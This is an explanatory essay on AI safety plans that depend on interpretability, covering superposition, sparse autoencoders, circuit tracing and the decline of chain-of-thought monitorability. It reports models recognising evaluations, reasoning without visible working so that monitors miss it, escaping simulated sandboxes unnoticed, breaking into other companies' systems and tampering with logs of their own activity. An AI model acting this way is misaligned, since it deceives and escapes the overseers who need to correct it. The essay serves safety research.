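# Interpretability-dependent AI safety strategies and the bet that model internals can be understood in time

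## Features, circuits and what researchers mean by a model's internals

Interpretability is research that explains what a trained AI model computes by studying the numbers inside it, which researchers can read and change while the model runs. Some plans for making advanced AI safe are called interpretability-dependent because developers cannot justify releasing a model without first using this research to look for dangerous goals inside it. Anyone who adopts such a plan is betting that a network has parts people can understand, that this is true of even the largest models, that the findings are reliable, and that the tools will be ready before people need them.

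### From text to activations

A language model, such as Google's Gemma or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, so the list for one word can include information from an earlier word. A second step, made of many simple units called neurons, processes each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list, so the list is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

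"Model internals" covers a model's activations and its weights. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input, so it changes with the input. The weights are billions of numbers that determine how each layer turns one list into the next, and they stay fixed once training ends. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) analyzes Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 34 layers, each of which produces a list of 2,560 numbers for each token. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 870,000 numbers in the running totals alone.

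Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to predict the text better. The mechanisms that produce these predictions emerge during training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, light and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the whole industry. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. They can inspect every number in a model without knowing why it produced one word rather than another.

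### Misalignment, deception and two ways of testing

Safety researchers worry that training could produce something dangerous along with useful abilities. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour serves ends its developers did not intend, possibly harmful ones, though it need not be malicious or conscious. Deception is a narrower term, which applies when a model leads people to believe something false because the false belief serves some end. A mistake about a date does not count.

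Testers can look for either problem from outside or inside the model. Black-box methods use only what a model says and does, including any visible reasoning it writes while working out an answer. White-box methods read or change its internals. Black-box testing takes few resources and catches many problems, but outward behaviour is least reliable as evidence when a model is deceptive. Amodei compares relying on it to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. White-box access is better than anything neuroscientists have for studying brains. As Anthropic points out, researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

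A model's written reasoning shows some of its internal computation, but not all of it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma to reason step by step, and decoded its activations into words as though the model had stopped at an intermediate layer. In about nine out of ten of the single-fact questions Gemma answered correctly, the final answer was already the top-ranked word before any reasoning appeared. This almost never happened on ordering puzzles, where Gemma seems to have needed the written steps. The researchers did not test whether the early answer caused the final one, but a reader could not tell from the text alone whether the answer was already present before the reasoning began.

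### Features and superposition

Trying to understand a language model by examining single neurons mostly fails, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). An older image model has a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

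Patterns spread over many neurons make better units of analysis than single neurons. A feature is a pattern of activation that represents something a person can name. Researchers usually treat it as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations, and the feature is more strongly present the further the activation extends in that direction. In the classic illustration, one takes the list of numbers for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and arrives at "queen". The definition of a feature is not settled, however. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and did not commit to any.

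Directions matter because a network can have more of them than it has neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions.

Two neurons that can take negative values can store three features as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products. If only A is active, the neurons hold (1, 0). The reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although B is absent. This error is called interference, and it occurs because the arrows overlap. Networks can remove it with little computation by applying ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number with zero.

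| Active features | Values of the two neurons | Readings for A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, recovery is perfect. With two, each comes back at half strength, and with all three the signal vanishes. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely coincide. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active about 3% of the time, and two or more coincide about 0.03% of the time. The example also produces polysemantic neurons. The first neuron responds to all three features, so a researcher watching it alone would struggle to say what it represents.

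Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that some stored more features than they had dimensions. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle. When features were always active, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. Networks without the ReLU step never stored extra features. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

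### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

If features overlap, someone has to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Write x for an activation, dᵢ for the direction of feature number i, and fᵢ(x) for how strongly that feature is active, which is never below zero. The rewritten activation is

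x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a fixed offset. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rewritten one. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies the strength of each active feature by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, adds up the results, and scales the sum by λ. When λ is zero, there is no pressure to use few features, and when λ is very high, the total is lowest with nearly every feature switched off and a poor reconstruction. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty and leave x̂ unchanged by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

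The three arrows above show why accuracy alone is not enough to choose between descriptions. A, B and C sum to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both A and 2A + B + C. Both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the one-feature description.

The formula has no term for meaning, so people or other AI models label the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others concerned lying and power-seeking. The researchers urged caution about these, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A deception feature could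 be active just because the model is processing a novel about a con man.

Safety researchers often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect one property chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is false. If a probe scores well, the activations correlate with the property, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that this does not establish that the model uses the property.

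Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a version of Claude, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network into understandable parts and the connections between them. It started with image models. By Amodei's account, between about 2014 and 2020 researchers including Chris Olah, first at Google and later at OpenAI, found neurons for wheels and for cars, and worked out that the car neuron depends on wheel neurons firing in earlier layers. Olah and Amodei then left to co-found Anthropic and turned to language models, where in 2021 they found simple copying mechanisms and soon ran into superposition. Sparse autoencoders offered a way to address superposition in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues applied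 them to a one-layer language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented the same approach in parallel. Researchers extended the work to commercial models in 2024 and to circuits in 2025, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced newer methods for reading a model's internals.

### A circuit, from Dallas to Austin

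A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of computation. In the standard example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model could produce the same output that way, or by having memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

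To find out, the researchers used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method builds a replacement model, an approximate copy of the original in which readable features (30 million in this case) replace the neurons. The researchers traced which features in the copy activated which others, discarded the links that contributed little, and grouped the remaining features by hand. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group that promotes naming a capital. Both routes led to features that promote the word "Austin". The researchers also found signs of a memorised shortcut operating alongside these routes.

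A diagram of the copy is only a hypothesis about Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the capital-naming group barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, the model produced words that were not capitals. To test the middle step, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" features had played no part in producing the answer, the model should still have answered "Austin".

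This example was chosen because it worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found six matching groups in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, and suppressing the "Texas" group again made the model name other states' capitals. Their groups consisted of ordinary neurons and were found without a sparse autoencoder, which has intensified a dispute over how much of an obstacle superposition is.

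Zahedi and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma. Replacing Texas with California in the activations at the word "Dallas" changed the model's answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Across 40 pairs of American cities, all from questions Gemma could already answer, the same edit produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random edits never did.

They could also clearly read Texas at a second place, the final word "is", in the layers just before the answer forms. But swapping it for another state there produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California" instead of naming a capital. A researcher who only read the activations could not have known that the model works out the capital from the representation of Texas at "Dallas".

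## The case for depending on interpretability, premise by premise

A safety plan is interpretability-dependent if its developer would have no grounds for deploying the model without interpretability. To argue that a model is safe enough to release, a developer might cite behavioural tests, monitoring during use, limits on what the model can access, and readings of its internals. If the argument still meets the developer's own standard for acceptable risk without those readings and whatever rests on them, the plan uses interpretability but doesn't depend on it.

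Whether a developer needs interpretability depends on its safety standard as well as its tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that behavioural tests would let through 10 of every 100 dangerous models, and that adding white-box tests would cut this to 5. If two developers run both kinds of test, one that tolerates 10 could drop the white-box tests and still deploy, but one that tolerates only 5 could not. A developer can also come to depend on interpretability without changing its plan, because a more capable model can do more damage and so calls for a stricter standard.

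| Role of interpretability | What the developer believes | What happens if interpretability fails | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only route | No other kind of evidence could show that a model is safe | Nobody can justify deployment, whatever else they do | Yes |
| Necessary part | Other evidence counts, but falls short alone | Deployment loses its justification | Yes |
| One layer among several | Each safeguard catches some failures that the others miss | Risk rises, but may stay within the standard | No |
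| Research aid | Interpretability helps researchers improve training and tests, but plays no direct part in the decision to deploy | Safety research slows down | No |

OpenAI's recent safety plan would lose much more without models' visible reasoning than without interpretability. A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is the degree to which observers can tell what a model is doing, for example whether it is about to cause harm. Monitors could look for this in activations, but so far OpenAI has relied on visible reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the GPT-6 Astra model that OpenAI released in September 2026, the company had no white-box techniques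 in use as a backup.

### The six premises and their combined odds

The case for making deployment depend on interpretability needs all of the following:

1. Black-box methods will not suffice to show that advanced models are safe.
2. Networks have parts that people can understand.
3. Researchers can read enough of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) at a bearable cost.
4. People can trust the readings.
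5. The tools arrive in time.
6. Developers can and will act on what they find.

The premise about black-box methods gives the reason to depend on interpretability. The other five concern whether developers can depend on it, and the consequences vary with which one is false. If the tools come late or cost too much, a developer who keeps to the plan cannot deploy, and pressure from competitors may lead it to abandon the plan. Untrustworthy readings are worse, because the developer then releases a dangerous model believing it is safe. Even accurate readings make no difference if developers will not act on evidence that a model is dangerous.

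Suppose someone is 80% confident in each premise, in every case on the assumption that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. Every step looks like a good bet, and the whole looks like a poor one. To reach even odds on the whole, this person would need about 89% confidence in each step.

The other 74% covers two outcomes. There is a 20% chance that black-box methods suffice, in which case a developer who depended on interpretability has wasted effort and perhaps held back a safe model. There is a chance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 54%, that developers need interpretability and do not get it, which is the most likely of the three outcomes on these numbers.

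The 80% figures are only illustrative, and the condition attached to them matters. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true on its own, the chance of all six being true could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how much the premises tend to be true together. They probably do tend to be true together to some extent. If networks turn out to have clean, understandable parts, they should take less work to read, and the readings should be easier to check. Someone who forgets this will set the later probabilities too low and be too pessimistic.

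Chain-of-thought monitoring also rests on a chain of premises. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold before reading a model's visible reasoning can protect anyone. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail because the monitor is weak or because it colludes with the model it is watching. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, the same arithmetic would give about a 33% chance that all five hold, so this alternative to interpretability would not look much better.

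Defenders of interpretability can reply that the calculation treats success as all or nothing. Understanding a fraction of a model, or catching half of the deceptive models, would still be useful. In the earlier example, the white-box tests missed five dangerous models in a hundred and still halved the number that got through. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, supports this reply by proposing to judge interpretability by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

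The reply is right, but it only supports using interpretability as one layer of a safety plan or as a research aid. If a developer's plan requires white-box evidence, that evidence has to reach a particular level, and partial progress toward it doesn't justify deployment. The 26% figure therefore still counts against depending on interpretability, even if partial success would make the research worthwhile.

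### Why a deceptive model's answers are weak evidence

The rest of the argument matters only if black-box methods fall short, and the oldest reason to expect this is that a model could be deceptive. Questioning a model or watching it in a test can reveal deception only if a deceptive model would respond differently from an honest one.

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and suppose an honest model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a deceptive model cannot tell the test from ordinary use, it might pass only 20% of the time, and a pass would then lower the chance of deception from 10% to about 2%. If it recognises the test and behaves well because of it, it might pass 95% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to 9.6%. More tests of the same sort would barely help, because a model that recognises one will probably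 recognise the next.

Models now often raise the possibility that they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. An honest model may well recognise a test, but a deceptive model would need to recognise it in order to pass, and testers can no longer assume that models lack this ability.

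### Visible reasoning as the main alternative

Reading a model's visible reasoning can reveal more than reading only its answer, because the model may write out quite different reasons before giving a reassuring answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. It recommends monitoring the reasoning alongside other methods and warns that some misbehaviour would still get through. The main reason for caution is that models don't always state their actual reasoning, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports.

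Even so, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported in December 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The study behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, used three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the addition influenced the model. In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the final answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task it could not finish. The leading models of the time were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

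It helped that those models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a difficult scheme would have left a trace. They were also poor at controlling what they wrote. In March 2026 OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form and content of their reasoning. It described their surprisingly low scores as good news, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either.

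On that evidence, premise 1 looked doubtful in the spring of 2026, since a black-box tool worked and interpretability was not obviously needed. But *Loss of Oversight*, which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI published in May, forecast that the foundations of oversight would erode unless someone intervened. The paper drew on 25 interviews with experts at AI developers, in government and elsewhere.

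### The decline of visible reasoning

By December, both of those helpful facts were becoming less true. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of leading models before their release. AISI gave the models mathematics problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. No model AISI had tested earlier solved problems rated above about 6 minutes.

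A separate group ran Astra on a wider set of tasks and reached a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time without visible reasoning. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. Astra came out in September 2026. Using data up to April of that year, the same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

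The more steps a model can complete without writing, the fewer plans it has to write down, although solving a mathematics problem is different from planning to deceive someone. Gemma, the small model that Zahedi and colleagues studied, still seemed to need written steps for puzzles. But according to the time-horizon estimate, Astra's largest gains came on tasks that need sequential reasoning, including puzzles.

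In OpenAI's November study, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and training on model-generated data affect monitorability. They measured monitorability indirectly, through how well a model reasons without writing out its reasoning and how well it controls the reasoning it does write.

For unwritten reasoning, the main factor was perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

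perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity went with better reasoning in the absence of visible working, and so did some changes of architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link and concluded that improving perplexity reliably increases what models can do without verbalising it.

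This finding supports premise 1 more strongly than any single score does, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining. A careful developer can avoid some threats to visible reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several, including pressure from monitors during training, which can teach a model to hide its intentions, and accidentally letting the reasoning influence the grade. But care can't remove a side effect of making the model better at its basic task. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). Mills also describes a press report that a new technique in Astra may have made its thinking less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often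 than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

The evidence on control is more mixed. When AISI's researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use. OpenAI found in March that control improved with model size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. In November it found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control, which makes the March result less reassuring.

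Both measures are stand-ins, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability directly across 12 models. How closely the two were related depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitoring test used. A model may be good at omitting a word from its reasoning without being good at concealing a motive.

However, the developers' direct measurements, like the proxies, suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that, in the company's standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind acknowledged a similar decline in Gemini 4 Argon. AISI also found that recent models more often escaped simulated restricted environments without alerting a monitor that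 saw only their actions. In AISI's full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the team had expected.

AISI finds that monitoring is still useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but fewer cases now meet either condition. AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself.

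### Segerie's objection and what became of it

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had challenged premise 1 much earlier, in 2023. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes through the proposed uses of interpretability and argues that most of those goals could be achieved better without it. It starts from a list by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, of "theories of impact", which are accounts of how a line of research would end up making AI safer. Nanda's list includes auditing models for deception and predicting what future systems will be like.

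Segerie's main complaint is that such lists make interpretability look valuable because it might contribute a little to many goals at once. Segerie would take each goal separately and ask what achieves it best. Someone who wants to catch deceptive models, for example, should compare interpretability with every other way of catching them. Segerie thought another method would usually work better. Researchers had mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact, and had rarely managed to predict anything in advance. It might even do harm, since knowledge of how models work can help people build more powerful ones.

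Richard Ngo, in the most upvoted reply to Segerie's post, objected that this is the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that Segerie gives three valid general reasons for doubt, but points out that, to support such a sweeping critique, Segerie must show that interpretability brings no noticeable gain in safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. A few plausible ways to achieve such a gain are therefore enough to answer the argument.

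Both replies are good reasons to fund interpretability, but they are little help to a developer deciding whether to depend on it, because a discovery that someone may make later can't justify releasing a model now. Segerie, arguing against dependence, demands that interpretability be compared with the alternatives for each goal. That still seems to me the right demand, and the dispute depends on how well the alternatives perform.

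For two years the alternatives to interpretability did well. Reading a model's visible reasoning became the most effective way to catch it misbehaving, and this required no understanding of features or circuits. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), a post for the evaluation organisation METR, examines recent incidents in which AI agents pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved, including breaking into other companies' systems. The agents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in activity logs. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, although the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has also caught agents trying to tamper with records of their own activity, and their reasoning stayed readable while they did so.

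Interpretability's record also gave Segerie some support. Orgad and colleagues, who work on interpretability, describe growing concern that much of the field's research has had no practical impact.

The events of 2026 weakened Segerie's strongest argument against using interpretability to catch deception, which was that other methods would do it better. The most promising of those methods is now getting worse, for reasons that developers cannot easily avoid. Rein, too, describes current models as bad at concealment but does not expect this to last, and warns that logs and reasoning help only while an agent cannot subvert them. But the decline of black-box methods does not improve white-box ones. As more of a model's reasoning moves out of the text and into its activations, interpretability becomes more important but also more difficult.

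Developers may also be able to repair visible reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning R is informative about its output Y. The measure is mutual information,

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about the output and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty left after reading the reasoning. If an observer thinks a model equally likely to refuse or comply, and the reasoning settles the question, the mutual information is one bit. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no direct practice at fooling one.

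Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression of its reasoning, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. But a text can predict an answer without giving the real reasons for it, so a high score doesn't guarantee honesty, and results from three test models may not carry over to Astra. If the method works on frontier models, premise 1 becomes much harder to defend. The method may also help interpretability, since the same training made probes better at predicting unsafe responses in models with undamaged reasoning.

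## What Anthropic's leaders have said interpretability should achieve, and by when

Anthropic made interpretability central to its research when it started. Its leaders have since written several times about what they hope it will achieve, and in 2025 they set a deadline. Their statements also show that Anthropic's safety plan has never depended on interpretability as much as some of the company's arguments imply.

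### One bet in a portfolio

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) lists mechanistic interpretability among the research directions the company was most excited about. Another was finding ways to supervise models on work that people struggle to check.

Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for a range of cases. In the optimistic case, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever the company does. In the pessimistic case, no technique can prevent such failures, and the company's job is to show this and warn others. Research matters most in the cases between. In the easier of these, developers can make a lot of progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, while in the harder ones, success at mechanistic interpretability "seems like our best bet".

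The 2023 plan therefore depended on interpretability only if the problem turned out to be fairly hard, and Anthropic expected to have trouble telling whether it was. If the company's other research succeeded in producing a model that behaved well even in "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to reveal bad intentions, that model might be safe or might only be pretending to be. Anthropic judged it nearly impossible to tell which with other approaches, but "merely very difficult with interpretability". This is a strong form of the premise that black-box methods will not suffice.

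Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and compared the hoped-for result to a code review, in which programmers read a program before trusting it. The review would "either identify unsafe aspects or else provide strong guarantees of safety". Researchers can find a flaw by understanding only the part of the network that contains it, but to guarantee that there are no flaws, they need to understand enough of the whole network to rule them out.

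In later statements, Amodei keeps the first aim and says little about the second. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that no amount of testing can make a developer sure what a model will do (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said models are "not like code, where you can do formal verification".

Chris Olah's aim is closer to what a guarantee would require. According to Amodei, earlier researchers had tried to explain why a network behaved in some specific way, and Olah was unusual in pursuing a "comprehensive effort to understand everything they do". The aim of understanding most or all of a network's mechanisms is now called ambitious interpretability. Pragmatic interpretability has the more modest aim of solving specific safety problems with whatever partial understanding works.

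At the CFR event, Amodei said the interpretability research Anthropic funded had no commercial value for roughly its first four years. *Core Views* set no date by which interpretability should succeed, and Anthropic wrote that it was not very attached to its research plans and would change direction if other work looked more promising.

### The scan Amodei wanted

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei described a more specific goal, an "MRI for AI". This checkup would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick the model into breaking its rules. It would also show what the model is good and bad at.

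Developers would alternate scans with training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models by level of danger and requires stricter safeguards at each higher level. In early 2025 the company's models were at level 2 and approaching level 3. Amodei thought scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, such as those at level 4.

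Amodei addresses a problem with the medical comparison in a footnote. A drug does not normally make a tumour invisible to the scanner, but training could hide a model's flaws from interpretability tools. He proposes treating interpretability like a test set, the data researchers keep out of training so they can check what a model has really learned. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what the scans show, and should avoid using scans too many times to adjust a single training run.

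A simple case shows why repeated scanning is risky. Suppose a training method always produces a flawed model, and a scan catches the flaw 90% of the time. If the developer retrains and rescans until it has ten models, and each scan's chance of a miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one flawed model passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. A developer who releases the model that passed has used the scan to select a model on which the scan fails. So the doctor in Amodei's comparison can't scan, treat and rescan as often as the comparison suggests.

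### Two dates that conflict

In April 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that, on the field's current trajectory, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts and runs in millions of copies, could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable" to deploy such systems while knowing nothing about how they work.

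On these estimates, the systems that most need checking could arrive at least three years before a mature tool for checking them. The gap doesn't quite disappear even if powerful AI arrives in 2029, the latest date in a forecast Amodei had given a month earlier. At the CFR event, he had said with 70 or 80% confidence that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners were two, three or maybe four years away.

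Anthropic's goal was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least three years ahead of Amodei's forecast for the mature tool. Amodei does not explain how the goal and the forecast fit together. I think it more likely that the goal was a stretch target, because the forecast assumes that the field carries on as it was, whereas the goal comes in a passage about Anthropic "doubling down" and others joining in. The goal might instead set a lower standard, since detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is less than a full scan of something far more advanced, but the two descriptions are very close and both describe a reliable tool.

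Amodei expected the tool to arrive after 2027, so it is a mistake to read the 2027 goal as a delivery date. A company can sensibly aim for something it doesn't expect to achieve, but it would be much less sensible to base a deployment decision on achieving it.

Amodei acknowledged the conflict and described it as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Part of the answer was that partial progress counts, since each advance helps researchers diagnose more problems and so improves the odds. The rest was a set of proposals for tipping the race:

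- **More research.** Amodei urged other AI companies, universities and neuroscientists to work on interpretability. Competitors also got a warning that Anthropic would try to make money from it in industries that have to explain their decisions.
- **Transparency rules.** Amodei saw no sense in requiring companies to scan their models when nobody could say what such a law should ask for. Governments should instead make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.
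- **Export controls.** If restrictions on chip sales to China gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could "spend" part of it on improving interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

If powerful AI is due in 2027, a two-year delay by democracies would move its arrival to 2029. By Amodei's estimates, that would give interpretability researchers enough time only if their work also sped up.

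The third proposal has a deeper problem, because using a lead means slowing down. In another footnote, Amodei doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down, comparing the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make it just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. If so, interpretability researchers would get extra time only after producing one of the most important results they needed it for.

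### What would count as meeting the 2027 goal

"By 2027" strictly means before 1 January 2027, which is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026, but it could also be read loosely as giving Anthropic until the end of 2027. The goal is too vague for anyone to judge at either date whether the company has met it.

Nobody can work out what share of a real model's problems a tool finds, because nobody has a complete list of them. Testers can get around this by planting problems in test models, because they then know the total. Amodei describes a small exercise of this kind, in which one team gave a model a flaw and several others tried to diagnose it, some with help from interpretability tools. But one flaw is too few to show whether a tool finds most problems, and planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

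A tool could also find most problems but miss the ones that matter most. Suppose there are 100 planted problems, made up of 90 ordinary weaknesses, such as a habit of flattering the user, and 10 hidden goals. A tool that finds 80 of the weaknesses and one hidden goal has detected 81% of the problems, but it has missed nine of the ten hidden goals, which safety researchers worry about most. A useful target would set a separate detection rate for each kind of problem.

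"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as misses, since a tool that flagged every model would never miss a problem. The goal also includes no comparison with cheaper methods. If black-box tests had already found 75 of the 81 problems in this example, interpretability would have added only six.

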